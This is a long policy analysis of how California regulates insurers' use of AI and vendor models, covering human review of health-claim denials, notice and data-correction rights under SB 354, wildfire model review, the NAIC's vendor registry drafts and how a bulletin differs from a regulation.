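Review times can expose the worst cases, such as a reviewer who denies 120 requests in an hour. The Cigna plaintiffs' allegation of mass denials is essentially about review time, and the company's records should help settle it. A long review time is weaker evidence of a good review, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

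Clinicians may accept nearly all of a model's recommendations because the model is good or because they review carelessly, and a blind second review can help show which. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 denials and clinicians accept 990. If a second group of clinicians reviewed the same requests without seeing the recommendations and judged 50 of them medically necessary, the first group must have accepted at least 40 wrong denials. An insurer could run this test on a sample every few months. It could also put deliberately wrong recommendations in the queue, using test cases instead of live ones, and count how many its reviewers catch.

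Most denials never get an independent second review. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1120, said that health insurers nationwide denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). That is fewer than about 100,000 appeals, so more than 99.8% of the denials would have stood even if insurers had reversed every one that was appealed. A high reversal rate would show that the first review had failed the patients who won their appeals, and an insurer should want to know whether its reviewers had simply followed a model in those cases. It would not prove that most denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

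A California Senate press release on SB 876 credits the department's review of more than 2,000 complaints from Los Angeles fire survivors with more than $338 million in additional property insurance payments, or very roughly $170,000 per complaint. The people who complained were not typical, and the figure does not show how the original mistakes arose. But employees presumably handled many of those claims, so putting a person in charge does not guarantee a correct payment.

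There is some evidence that claims software can raise denials overall. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, a note for employers, cites a US Senate committee report that linked AI-based software to a surge in denials of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) at the largest insurers. A higher denial rate could in principle reflect better detection of unnecessary care, but someone would have to review the denied cases again to find out.

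### The case for automating more

Insurers' best argument for using AI is speed, especially after a disaster. The Los Angeles fires produced 42,121 claims, according to Insurance Journal's *California Bill Would Require Insurer Claims Handling Plans, and Double Penalties* (2026). A year later, insurers had paid 94% of them in full or in part. No company's normal staff includes enough adjusters for a week like that, and software that values the simple claims frees experienced adjusters to handle claims for destroyed houses.

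The charges against State Farm General support this argument. Of the 398 alleged violations, 150 were late decisions, payments or replies, or missing notices that the company needed more time. Another 65 involved standard information that the company left out or got wrong, such as the time limit for suing. Ordinary software could prevent many of these 215 violations, more than half the total, by tracking dates and inserting the right text, without judging any claims. But the list also includes 20 unreasonably low offers and 18 inadequate investigations, and a badly designed model could make those problems worse.

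A second advantage is consistency, because a fixed model gives the same estimate for the same photographs, whereas a customer with 12 handlers may hear 12 opinions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) acknowledged that AI can be far more accurate and reliable than people, but warned that it can also reinforce bias and "mask it with the guise of mathematical neutrality". Bias in a model can affect every claim it assesses, not only those assigned to one adjuster.

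The published figures on efficiency and fraud are less persuasive. *P&C policyholders warm to AI tools, but not to AI decision-makers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an Accenture survey of insurance executives around the world, in which 90% planned to spend more on AI in 2026 and many reported faster claims work and better combined ratios. The combined ratio, which compares an insurer's claims and expenses with its premiums, improves just as much when the company underpays honest customers as when it catches fraud. Insurers could make a stronger case by publishing how many flagged claims turned out to be fraudulent and how long the honest customers waited.

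### What customers think

Recamara's article is mainly about a February 2026 online poll of more than 1,000 US adults. Insurity, which ran the poll, sells software to insurers and has an interest in growing acceptance of AI. The share of respondents who thought it a good idea for their insurer to use AI to improve services rose from 20% in 2025 to 39%. The share who would be less likely to buy from an insurer that publicly uses AI fell from 44% to 36%.

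The poll's results on important decisions are somewhat more believable because they are much less helpful to a software company. While 46% would let AI generate a quote, only 22% would be comfortable with AI filing a claim for them and 16% with AI canceling or renewing a policy. Nearly half expressed distrust when the poll described AI as determining claim approvals, fraud flags or policy changes. About a third said they trusted AI-driven insurance decisions, and 26% wanted more information before forming an opinion. The published results do not distinguish between a model making the decision and an adjuster following a model's recommendation, so they offer little guidance on how much human involvement would satisfy people.

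## Transparency and privacy: what customers are told and what data may be used

The law gives Californians some rights to information about an automated decision, but they can learn more about the data than about the model. For example, suppose a woman buying a house applies for home insurance. The insurer gets a roof condition score from one company and a report of past claims from another. Its software combines these with other facts into a score of 48 out of 100. The minimum is 60, so the software rejects her application before any employee sees it.

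### What the insurer must tell her

Under California's Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Act, in force since 1981, this refusal is an adverse underwriting decision. The insurer must give its reason and the specific information behind it, and the woman can ask to see, correct or delete what the company holds about her, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 354* (2026). SB 354, a new version of the act, replaces it on 1 July 2028 and keeps these rights.

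The new version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 354* (2026), requires an insurer that refuses a home policy to give specific written reasons at the time. The applicant then has 90 business days to ask for more information. Within 21 business days of that request, the insurer must send the applicant the items of personal information that support its reasons, with the names and addresses of the institutions that supplied them.

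The act does not define how specific a reason must be. A homeowner can do nothing with a vague reason such as "Your property score was too low." If she is told "Aerial photographs show missing shingles," she can check the roof or repair it.

Any customer can also request a copy of their personal information, without waiting for a refusal. The insurer has 30 business days to provide it, identify the sources and list everyone who has received the information in the current year and the three before it. Personal information includes inferences that build a profile of someone's habits, finances or health, so a score predicting how a person will behave probably counts. A roof score is less certain to count because it describes a building, though the insurer has linked it to the customer's household.

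If the photograph predates a new roof, she can ask for a correction. The insurer must make it within 30 business days or explain in writing why it won't. If it refuses, she can complain to the commissioner or add a statement to the file. If the insurer corrects the record, it must also notify the vendor that supplied the incorrect information. But the act does not require it to score her again or reconsider its refusal to insure her, so she may have to reapply. A second insurer must not refuse her merely because the first one did.

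Customers get less explanation for a high price than for a refusal. For home and car insurance, a higher rate generally counts as an adverse decision only if the insurer relied on information that differs from what the customer provided. A driver who answered every question correctly and got an expensive quote from a model would usually have no right to know why.

### When the insurer used a consumer report

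The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a further notice if the insurer refused her even partly because of a consumer report, such as a claims history from a company that compiles these reports. The insurer must name the company, say that the company did not make the decision, and tell her that she can dispute errors and has 60 days to request a free copy of the report. The company normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. An insurer that relied on a credit score must also disclose the score. The federal act also covers price increases, so it applies to some decisions that the state act does not.

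The federal notice requirement may not cover the roof score. A consumer report contains information about matters such as a person's creditworthiness, character or way of living, and the vendor could argue that missing shingles describe the house rather than its owner. If that argument succeeded, the customer would get a federal notice about her claims history but would have to rely on state law to learn about the roof score.

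State law also limits how insurers may use data pooled by the industry. An insurer may not base a refusal of coverage on personal information from an organization that gets its data mainly from insurers, although it may use further information that it finds by following up. Claims histories often come from such organizations, so software that refused coverage based only on such a history would seem to break this rule, even if the history were accurate.

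### What SB 354 changes

Lara sponsored SB 354, and the governor signed it on 27 September 2026. Insurance trade groups had opposed an earlier version, arguing that its consent rules were stricter than the European Union's. They preferred to work on the NAIC's new model privacy rules, expected in 2027. The legislature went ahead but made concessions, dropping provisions that would have let customers sue over a wider range of violations, including faulty notices, and see publicly available information that an insurer held about them.

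The new act bans insurers from selling personal information. They may use it only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to a permitted or disclosed purpose, and they need prior consent to share it for most purposes unrelated to insurance. However, customers can't opt out of processing that is reasonably necessary for an insurance transaction such as underwriting, so the applicant could not have refused to let the insurer score her.

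Insurers may also use customers' information to develop pricing models and test underwriting algorithms, subject to Proposition 103 and the laws against unfair discrimination. The same list includes "customer lifetime value modeling", which estimates how much a customer will be worth to the company over the years. Such a model usually has to predict which customers will stay, and an insurer needs the same prediction for unlawful price optimization. The department would have to check how the company used the result.

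Customers who are told where an insurer got their data may still not know where the data originated. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told legislators that General Motors had shared data with LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company, and that this had hurt customers' insurance. If an insurer named only LexisNexis as its source, a driver might not realize that the data came from their car.

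The new act does not require insurers to tell customers that they used AI or how a model works, although the legislative committee had listed algorithmic decision-making among the modern problems the old act failed to address. The commissioner may add items to the required privacy notice by regulation, so the department could require disclosure of AI use without another bill.

### Why the state's automated decision rules mostly miss insurance

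California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), has a separate regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The agency's rules on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

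If the rules covered the refused applicant, the insurer would have to tell her in advance that it planned to use the technology and explain how the technology worked. She could opt out, unless the insurer offered an appeal to a person with the authority to change the decision. Afterward, she could ask how the system had processed her information and how the insurer had used the result.

The rules do not appear to cover her. The agency's November 2024 proposal included insurance among the significant decisions, but the final version covers financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare services. The agency explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it had removed insurance to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement, and that it might revisit the definition.

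Under a second exemption, insurers must follow the CCPA only for personal information "not subject to the Insurance Code and its regulations", according to myctrl.tools' *7271(a)*, a copy of the provision. An early draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2023) focused instead on the insurer's purpose in using the information. Under either wording, information someone supplied to get an insurance quote would almost certainly be exempt, but information about an insurer's job applicants generally would not be. From January, an insurer whose software rejects a job applicant without human involvement may have to explain to the applicant how the software works, although it would not have to give that explanation to someone it had refused to insure.

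Some lawyers think the boundary is less clear. *Calif. Automation Rules Highlight Insurance AI Challenges* (Gross, 2026) quotes Karin Scherner Aldama, who represents policyholders, as saying that underwriting and claims decisions could arguably fall under the rules regardless of what the insurance code covers. That is hard to argue for an ordinary refusal, because "insurance" was deleted from the list. The argument is more plausible for health insurers, because healthcare services are still listed. But SB 1120 already requires a clinician to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, and the automated decision rules apply only when no person is meaningfully involved.

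The agency also narrowed that part of the rules, from technology that substantially facilitated a human decision in the proposed version to only technology that replaces or substantially replaces one in the final version. Consumer Watchdog warns in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* that companies may claim human oversight that exists "in name only". The final definition offers some protection against this, because the reviewer must understand the system's output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

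The agency could put insurance back on the list, but from July 2028 SB 354 will override state privacy laws inconsistent with it. A rule requiring insurers to explain their models would therefore more naturally come from the insurance commissioner.

### Telling people that AI was used, why it decided and how well it works

An insurer can disclose that it used AI, why the system reached a particular result, or how well the system performs across all customers. People often call all three transparency, but each kind of disclosure helps different people.

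| Disclosure | Who benefits most | Insurance privacy law from July 2028 | Privacy agency's rules, where they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was used | Customers who want a person to review the decision | Not required | Required before use |
| Why it reached the result | The customer affected | Reasons, supporting information and sources | Logic and outcome, on request |
| How it performs overall | Regulators, researchers and consumer groups | Not required | Not required |

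Knowing that an insurer used AI does little to help a customer who cannot opt out or appeal, but it can still matter in court. Three plaintiffs in the Cigna case could not show that the company's program had been used to deny their treatment. A notice naming the program would have settled the question.

The reasons for a result are more useful to the applicant. Suppose the insurer started her score at 80, then took off 15 points for the roof, 9 for overhanging trees and 8 for distance from a fire station. A new roof would raise her score from 48 to 63, enough to pass. Trimming the trees would raise it only to 57, so if the insurer's letter mentioned just the trees, she could trim them and still be refused.

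This arithmetic works because each factor has a fixed number of points. A machine learning model has no such table, so a list of the most important factors might not show what a repair would achieve. The insurer could find out by running the same application again with a sound roof, and tell her the result.

Neither disclosure would reveal that the model mistakes solar panels for damage on one roof in 20. Finding that error requires comparing many scores with inspections. The error rate would help the department decide whether insurers may keep using the model. It would be less useful to an individual, though an applicant with solar panels would have good reason to ask for an inspection.

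### Gaming, trade secrets and notices nobody reads

One objection to fuller explanations is that customers will learn to game the model. The risk depends on what they can change. A driver who learns that annual mileage below 8,000 brings a discount may be tempted to understate hers. A homeowner who learns that she lost her policy because of her roof can improve her score by repairing it, which also makes a claim less likely. The danger is greatest with fraud scores, because people who know which signs are suspicious could avoid them. The new insurance privacy act already lets insurers withhold information about fraud investigations, and the privacy agency's rules have a similar exception.

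Trade secrets are a better reason to protect a whole model than to withhold the reasons for one refusal. A competitor would learn little from a letter about missing shingles, though it could perhaps reconstruct part of a formula from thousands of letters that gave exact points. The privacy agency lets businesses leave trade secrets out of their explanations. SB 354 requires confidentiality for material that insurers give the commissioner under the act. It includes the legislature's finding that protecting such information "strongly outweigh[s]" the public's interest in seeing it. Overall performance figures need not reveal a formula, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold an error rate.

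The complaint that customers don't read notices is harder to dismiss. In SB 354 the legislature called current privacy notices "confusing and uninformative", then required a new one covering at least 12 subjects and another notice each year. Insurers whose practices have not changed can often send a shorter version. Independent agents complained that an earlier version of the bill would burden every client relationship with "layered notices" and documented consent. Adding a sentence about AI to such a notice would probably inform very few people.

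Customers are probably more likely to read a notice sent after a refusal than one sent before the decision, because they have just lost something and want to know why. The privacy agency proposed a notice for adverse decisions but dropped it to reduce the number of notices businesses must send, reasoning that consumers would still get one before the decision. Insurance law still requires a notice after an adverse decision, so the department could make the explanations in it more useful by defining what counts as a specific reason when a model makes the decision.

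## Responsibility for vendors' data and models

An insurer can explain a refusal only as well as it understands the model behind it, and it may have bought that model from a company that keeps its workings secret. Lawson and colleagues point out that insurance departments do not directly regulate such vendors, which is probably why the RUAI Survey and the workshop both single them out. The problem is common, because vendors supplied at least part of most models in the NAIC's health survey.

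A vendor's mistake can also spread further than an insurer's. Suppose five home insurers buy the same roof model, and it scores one woman's roof incorrectly. The second insurer may not refuse her merely because the first one did, but it can refuse her based on the same score. Each of the five may receive one complaint and treat it as a fluke. Only the vendor, or a regulator with a list of the vendor's customers, can notice the pattern.

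### One roof score, from vendor to regulator

The vendor trains its model on aerial photographs that people have labeled as showing sound or damaged roofs. It has the code, the photographs and its own test results, but it may not know that one insurer refuses to cover any house scoring below 60, or which houses later had claims. The insurer knows both, but typically receives only a score, a technical summary and perhaps a list of visible defects from the vendor.

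| | Code and training photographs | Test results | Cutoff score and later claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes | Its own | Often not |
| Insurer | Usually not | Its own, and any the vendor shares | Yes |
| Department | If the vendor or insurer supplies them | If the vendor or insurer supplies them | From the insurer, on request |
| Homeowner | No | No | No, only the reasons for a refusal |

The insurer can test the model without seeing the code by sending inspectors to a sample of houses and comparing their findings with the scores. It needs to do this even if the vendor's tests were honest, because its customers' houses may differ from the ones the vendor tested. Suppose the model mistakes solar panels for damage on one in five of the roofs that have them. If only 5% of the roofs in the vendor's test had panels, the model would misjudge 1% of the roofs in the test, which sounds tolerable.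 If 25% of the insurer's California customers have panels, it would misjudge the roofs of 5% of those customers. The inspectors would find the wrong scores and could probably guess the cause, but only the vendor can correct the model.

The contract may stop the insurer from going further, since a software license can forbid a customer to take the program apart or show the documentation to anyone else. The NAIC's model bulletin is lenient on this point. According to NAIC committee papers (2024), a regulator proposed adding the words "contractual rights regarding" to a passage on auditing vendors during drafting. With that wording, insurers are expected to use whatever audit rights they have, so an insurer that never negotiated any has none to use. Iowa commissioner Ommen agreed that insurers should be responsible for compliance but said that regulators had more work to do on vendors.

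A large insurer can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor allows it to inspect the model, but a small one probably has to accept the standard contract. The department's 2022 bulletin requires insurers of any size to do their own due diligence before using a tool, so an insurer that signs away its chance to inspect a model is taking a legal risk.

### How California reviews wildfire models

California already has one procedure for examining a vendor's model closely. When Lara let home insurers set rates with catastrophe models, the regulations included a review of a model before an insurer applies for a rate based on it.

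A wildfire model simulates thousands of possible fire seasons. For each simulated fire, it estimates which houses would burn and what the damage would cost. A house's expected yearly loss is then

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

where $p_i$ is the yearly probability of fire $i$ and $L_i$ is the damage that fire would do to the house. In an invented example, a house that costs $600,000 to rebuild burns down in 100 of 50,000 simulated years, so its expected loss is $1,200 a year. If the vendor assumed that embers travel farther, and the house burned down in 200 of those years, the expected loss would double to $2,400.

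Past claims are little help in choosing between the two figures, because at either rate most such houses would go a century without burning. Someone reviewing a wildfire model therefore has to judge the assumption about embers directly, whereas an actuary can check a car insurer's mileage relativity against last year's accidents.

The department calls its review the Pre-Application Required Information Determination. The formal result is a decision about what insurers must disclose about the model when they later apply for a rate. The vendor documents its data and methods, including how the model simulates the spread of fire and calculates the resulting damage, and how the vendor tested the results. Department staff examine this material with help from outside specialists. Models from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company completed the review in 2025.

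Completing the review does not determine anyone's premium. An insurer still needs prior approval for its rates, and it could put poor data about the houses it insures into a good model. The review also covers only models used to set rates, so the roof score, which our insurer uses to decide whom to cover, gets no comparable advance review.

The department wanted insurers to sell more policies where fire danger is high in return for being allowed to use these models. The California Department of Insurance's *Sustainable Insurance Strategy Updates (2023-2024)* describes a commitment by insurers to cover underserved areas at risk of wildfire at a rate of at least 85% of their statewide market share. An insurer with 10% of the state's home insurance market would need at least 8.5% of the market in those areas. This commitment addresses the fear that the models will only raise prices, but not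 the objection that they are secret.

### Trade secrets and the right to inspect a rate

Proposition 103 lets the public inspect the information that insurers give the commissioner under its rate provisions, but vendors regard their code, and often their assumptions, as trade secrets. This conflict had already come up at a workshop the department held to gather opinions on catastrophe models. Presenters discussed how insurers could use the models and still comply with the inspection rule, according to United Policyholders' *California insurance workshop addresses legal, transparency issues*. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, one of 30 presenters, called the state's insurance market "fragile" and wanted the rules modernized.

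Consumer Watchdog, which also opposes secret risk scores, thinks this kind of modernization defeats the purpose of the law. It told the commissioner that companies were pressing for "secret algorithms, models and Artificial Intelligence" in place of data. In the wildfire example, a member of the public might learn from a rate filing that the model's expected loss is $2,400. Unless she can also see the assumption about embers, which is the main reason for the rate, she has no way to argue that the expected loss should be $1,200.

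Modeling companies answer that their programs take years to build and that a competitor could copy them from a public file. As with the reasons for a refusal, this is a stronger argument for protecting the whole program than for hiding one part of it, such as how far the vendor thinks embers travel. But vendors have some leverage, because a company that had to publish everything might not offer its model in California.

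The department in effect offers its own review as the answer. Its specialists can question a vendor at length about material that most of the public would struggle to interpret. Outsiders can also take part, but they must sign a nondisclosure agreement to see confidential material. A consumer group that signed could challenge the ember assumption before the department but might be unable to tell policyholders what was wrong with it. This is better than no outside scrutiny, but it isn't public inspection in the ordinary sense.

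A partial solution would be to publish what each model predicts for the same few hundred imaginary houses. Some pairs of houses could differ in only one respect, such as whether the owner has cleared the brush. Homeowners could then see how much such work changes each model's prediction, and researchers could see where the models' predictions differ. A competitor would learn something from the results, but probably not enough to rebuild the model.

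A public model would help more. In September 2024 the California Department of Insurance and Cal Poly Humboldt, a state university, announced a joint effort to create the nation's first public wildfire catastrophe model. If the public model estimated a house's expected loss at $1,200 and a private model estimated $2,400, the department could ask the vendor to explain the difference, though the difference alone would not show which model was right. Anyone could check how the public model reached its estimate.

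Jane Kim has proposed a mandatory public program to cover wildfire damage to existing homes, with premiums based partly on each home's wildfire risk, according to Jergler. The program would need a way to estimate that risk. A public model would remove much of the dispute over secret wildfire pricing, but the dispute would continue within the program if the state licensed a private model. The proposal would need the support of the legislature and the governor.

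### The NAIC's framework for vendors

Lawson and colleagues expected the NAIC to produce a model law on vendors in 2026, possibly with licensing. The NAIC has instead taken a milder approach. The NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), a draft from 9 December, would have required vendors to register before insurers could use their products for pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing or fraud detection. States could also have required a vendor to file a particular model, for example because its methods were opaque or customers had complained, and then approved it, with or without conditions, or rejected it. The draft left blank who would judge a vendor's governance program.

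Regulators said in February that they wanted timely access to information about vendors' products without making insurers less accountable, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). The industry disliked much of the plan. Carlton Fields' *NAIC’s Third-Party Data and Model Vendors Regulatory Framework Strikes Some Sour Notes* predicted trouble over registration, annual attestations, regulators' access and notices of changes. Gyger and Bayerle (2026), writing for the American Council of Life Insurers, called a mandatory framework unnecessary because the model bulletin already gave guidance on vendors. But that guidance is addressed to insurers and does little to help a regulator with questions that only the vendor can answer.

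By 23 March the working group had agreed to start with a registry focused on governance and to address pricing and underwriting first, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The next draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), is dated 8 July and was still current in August. It covers only property and casualty insurance, and registration is now voluntary. Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *NAIC Report*, attribute the narrower scope to comments on the earlier draft and describe it as the first phase of a longer project. For now, the framework does not cover programs that estimate damage from photographs, score claims for fraud or compare medical requests with an insurer's criteria.

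The roof vendor would join a registry run by the NAIC, name its owners and responsible officers, and list the insurers that had bought its product. It would document the model's purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations and performance, and how it validated that the model works for its intended use. Regulators could ask for the results of any bias tests, change logs showing what the vendor altered and when, and audit trails that let someone reconstruct what happened in a particular case.

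These records would matter to a homeowner whose score fell from 66 to 52 although nobody had touched her roof. If the audit trail showed that a new version of the model produced the second score, and the change log showed that the vendor had just changed how the model detects shadows, the department would know to investigate that change. It could then ask how many other scores fell that week. Vendors would also have to notify the registry of material changes without being asked.

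How much a vendor submits at registration would depend on whether it says it sells data or models. The draft counts the output of another company's model as data when an insurer feeds that output into its own model. A company that scores roofs could therefore register as a data vendor and document the source, accuracy and completeness of its information, without at first describing the assumptions behind its scores. But the draft recognizes that a company can be both kinds of vendor, so a regulator could insist on both sets of documents.

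Each year, a senior person at the vendor with technical expertise would have to attest that its governance program works and that its products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. The second attestation is demanding because whether a roof score is lawful depends partly on the cutoff each insurer chooses and what else it considers, which the vendor may not know. A cautious vendor would want insurers to tell it how they use the score, which might be a useful side effect of the requirement.

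Calling the whole plan "voluntary" is a little misleading. If an insurer uses a vendor's model, the insurer or the vendor must file it when a regulator asks, and if the vendor withholds information, the regulator may bar insurers in the state from using its product. In California this threat would matter more for rates, which need prior approval, than for underwriting, which regulators scrutinize less in advance.

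The draft's confidentiality terms could cause particular difficulty in California. The NAIC is not subject to any state's open records law, and it would share material that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that have the authority to keep it confidential. If Proposition 103, which lets the public inspect rates, required California to disclose such material, the NAIC might not send it to the department. The department would then have less information than regulators in other states. California could perhaps avoid this by requesting the material for an examination instead of a rate application, although consumer groups would have reason to object if the same documents were also used to justify a rate.

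The working group had hoped to present a version for adoption at its autumn meeting, according to Baysinger and colleagues. Instead, its chair, Jason Lapham of Colorado, opened a version dated 4 November for comment at the meeting on 16 November, according to the NAIC's *Exposure Document Index*. The title still refers only to property and casualty pricing and underwriting, but the terms may differ from those of the July version. Comments are due on 30 December, the same day as insurers' answers to the RUAI Survey, so companies will be describing their vendors to California while commenting to the NAIC on how to regulate those vendors.

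### Who should answer for a bought model

Under existing law, only the insurer is responsible. This costs the state little and gives the insurer a strong reason to choose vendors carefully, since it can't blame one for an unlawful refusal. But it also creates a lot of duplicate work. If 40 insurers use the roof model, the department may have to ask each of them about it and receive only secondhand accounts. The department could strengthen this approach by telling insurers not to use a model unless the contract lets both the insurer and the department inspect it. Vendors would then have to allow inspection or lose customers in a large state. Some might accept the loss, and small insurers with no models of their own would suffer most.

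Registration would let the vendor explain its model once. Regulators would also learn which insurers use it, so when a fault came to light they could contact all 40 insurers instead of waiting for complaints about each. Vendors would have to pay for the documentation and annual updates, and would presumably pass some of the cost on to insurers. The main weakness is that registration doesn't include testing the model. A vendor with an excellent governance program can still have a model that misreads solar panels. If registration is voluntary, the vendors with the worst records also have the least reason to sign up.

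Direct regulation would let a department order the vendor itself to correct the model, which would fix the problem for every insurer and homeowner. The December 2025 draft came fairly close to this by including a power to reject individual models. This would be the most expensive choice, because a state would need enough specialists to judge vendors' products. It would also need legal authority over companies that sell no insurance. Direct regulation could also delay improvements. If each new version needed approval, a vendor that had corrected the solar panel error might have to keep selling the faulty version for months. Insurers might also check models less carefully, assuming that any model the state had approved must be sound.

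Both NAIC drafts keep the insurer fully responsible whatever the vendor does, which seems right because the insurer chooses the cutoff and decides what to do about a doubtful score. The July draft calls for insurers to test a bought model on their own customers and to have contracts that give regulators access. The wildfire review suggests that a department can closely examine a few models that affect many people, but it could hardly do the same for every fraud score and damage estimator on the market. To choose which models to examine, the department would first need to know which ones California insurers have in common. The RUAI Survey could provide this information if it asks for each vendor's name, the product and version, and whether the contract lets the department inspect the model.

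## How the answers could become rules

Even with a full list of the models that California insurers share, the department would have to act on what it learns to change how insurers use them. The inquiry has four possible outcomes, which differ greatly in speed and legal force.

| Outcome | Who decides | Earliest realistic date | Does it bind insurers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | The commissioner | Immediately | Existing law still does |
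| Bulletin | The commissioner | Early 2027 | Only as far as existing law already does |
| Regulation | The commissioner, subject to a legal review | Around the start of 2028 | Yes, within powers the legislature has granted |
| Bill | The legislature and the governor | Usually January 2028 | Yes, and it can grant new powers |

Suppose the survey shows that 40 home insurers use the same roof model to decide which policies to renew, and that only six have ever compared its scores with inspections. The department could send examiners to some of the other 34 without any new rule, because California already forbids discrimination in nonrenewals. It might also hope for voluntary pledges. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* reports that many health insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues.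 A pledge can change behavior quickly, but breaking one is not in itself illegal.

The department may well end up adopting nothing new, since its 2022 workshop has still not led to a general regulation on insurers' AI.

### Why a bulletin cannot add a duty

A bulletin is a letter from the commissioner telling insurers how the department understands the law. It needs no hearing, so the department can write one in days, and a later commissioner can withdraw it just as easily.

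A bulletin cannot create obligations. California's Administrative Procedure Act defines a regulation as any standard of general application that a state agency adopts to implement, interpret or make specific the law it enforces. An agency may not enforce such a standard until it has followed the Act's formal procedure, even if it calls the document a bulletin or a manual. Lawyers call a standard issued without that procedure an underground regulation. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court held a labor agency's written policy on overtime void for this reason. The court gave the policy no weight and interpreted the underlying overtime rules for itself.

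In the roof example, the department could write in a bulletin that the ban on unfair discrimination covers nonrenewals based on aerial photographs, since that follows directly from the law, but it could not use one to order every insurer to inspect 200 roofs a year. The 2022 bulletin's requirement that insurers do their own due diligence before they use a tool falls somewhere in between. If the department fined a company for too little due diligence, the company could ask which statute requires it.

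The California Department of Insurance has an easier task when the legislature has already created a duty, because it only has to explain the duty, not find a legal basis for it. Its May 2025 guidance, for example, explains a single subdivision of the Insurance Code, in which SB 1120 had already barred software from denying care.

### The model bulletin and the Texas bulletin

The NAIC's model bulletin reminds insurers that existing law applies to decisions made with AI. It also sets out how regulators expect insurers to govern their AI systems, including through a written program, and what information regulators may request in an examination. Nearly half of the states had issued a version by the end of 2025, and the NAIC's overview, updated in April 2026, gives no newer total. California has relied on its own bulletin, which is a year and a half older than the NAIC's.

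Texas also wrote its own bulletin. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026), dated 12 June, lists ten chapters of the state's insurance code that already apply to AI. Under two of them, only a licensed agent may solicit or receive an application for insurance, and only a licensed adjuster may investigate or adjust a loss. These licensing laws could limit what an AI agent may do on its own, even though legislators wrote them with people in mind.

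In the bulletin's most demanding passage, the Texas regulator writes that when an insurer uses AI to make a consequential decision, it "expects a person to review and agree with all decisions before action is taken". That would presumably include approvals, so an insurer that sells car policies online within minutes might need an employee to agree to each sale. This depends on what counts as consequential, which the bulletin does not define. Yet the regulator also writes that its goal is not "to prescribe specific practices or documentation requirements".

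Those two statements are hard to reconcile. As the bulletin describes them, the ten chapters ban AI from making adverse decisions in utilization review but don't require a person to approve an ordinary underwriting decision. California's department could copy the sentence as advice, but if it fined an insurer for ignoring that advice, the insurer would have a good argument that the sentence was an underground regulation.

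The model bulletin relies more on paperwork than the Texas bulletin does, and an insurer can satisfy much of it with a well-written program. The Texas regulator does not specify the paperwork but wants a person involved in each important decision. Neither bulletin sets a limit on how often a model may be wrong.

### How a regulation gets made

The workshop on 15 December comes before any proposed rule, possibly by more than one step. When a proposal is complex, California law requires the agency to discuss it with the people it would affect before the formal process begins. The California Department of Insurance held such a discussion about its Long-Term Solvency Planning Regulation in November 2025. The department wrote in the invitation that the event was not a formal hearing and that the invitation did not "constitute a Notice of Proposed Action", the document that officially opens a rulemaking.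 If the AI workshop has no draft text, the department will probably want a second discussion after it writes a draft.

The department has a year to finish the rule once it publishes the Notice of Proposed Action. Along with the notice, it must publish the rule's exact text, an estimate of the costs and an Initial Statement of Reasons, which explains what problem the rule addresses and why each provision is necessary. The survey answers would be most useful in that statement. For example, a finding that 34 of 40 insurers have never checked their roof scores would be a much stronger reason for a testing rule than a claim that insurers may be relying on inaccurate scores.

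The department must put the data it relies on in a public file. If it has promised insurers confidentiality, it could probably include only combined figures. Insurers might then dispute those figures, and nobody outside the department could check them.

After the notice, the public has at least 45 days to comment. If the department has not scheduled a hearing, anyone can require one by asking at least 15 days before the comment period ends. The department must respond to every relevant objection and recommendation in a Final Statement of Reasons, which it does not have to do for comments made at a workshop.

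The department can change the text in response to comments. If the change is substantial but people could have foreseen it from the original notice, the department must allow at least 15 more days for comment. This would apply if, for example, insurers persuaded it to require tests of roof scores every two years instead of annually. Switching from testing the scores to banning them would be too large a change and would need a new notice.

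Finally, the Office of Administrative Law, a separate state agency, has 30 working days to review the regulation. Its lawyers check that the department has shown the rule to be necessary, has the legal authority to adopt it and has identified the law it carries out. They also check that the text is clear, fits with other laws and does not needlessly duplicate them, but they do not consider whether the policy is wise.

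Legal authority could be the hardest of these requirements for an AI rule to meet. The department approves rates before insurers use them, but it has no comparable power over most underwriting decisions, so a rule requiring insurers to get roof models approved in advance might fail the review. A rule defining how specific the reasons for a refusal must be seems more likely to pass, because the legislature already requires insurers to give reasons.

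Insurers can also challenge a regulation in court after it takes effect. An insurance trade group sued over a regulation that took effect in 2011 on how insurers estimate the cost of rebuilding a home, and two lower courts ruled that the commissioner had exceeded his authority. After six years, the California Supreme Court sided with the department in *Association of California Insurance Companies v. Jones* (2017), holding that the commissioner's power to make rules about unfair insurance practices covered misleading estimates. The decision might help a future commissioner defend a rule that prohibits misleading claims about human review.

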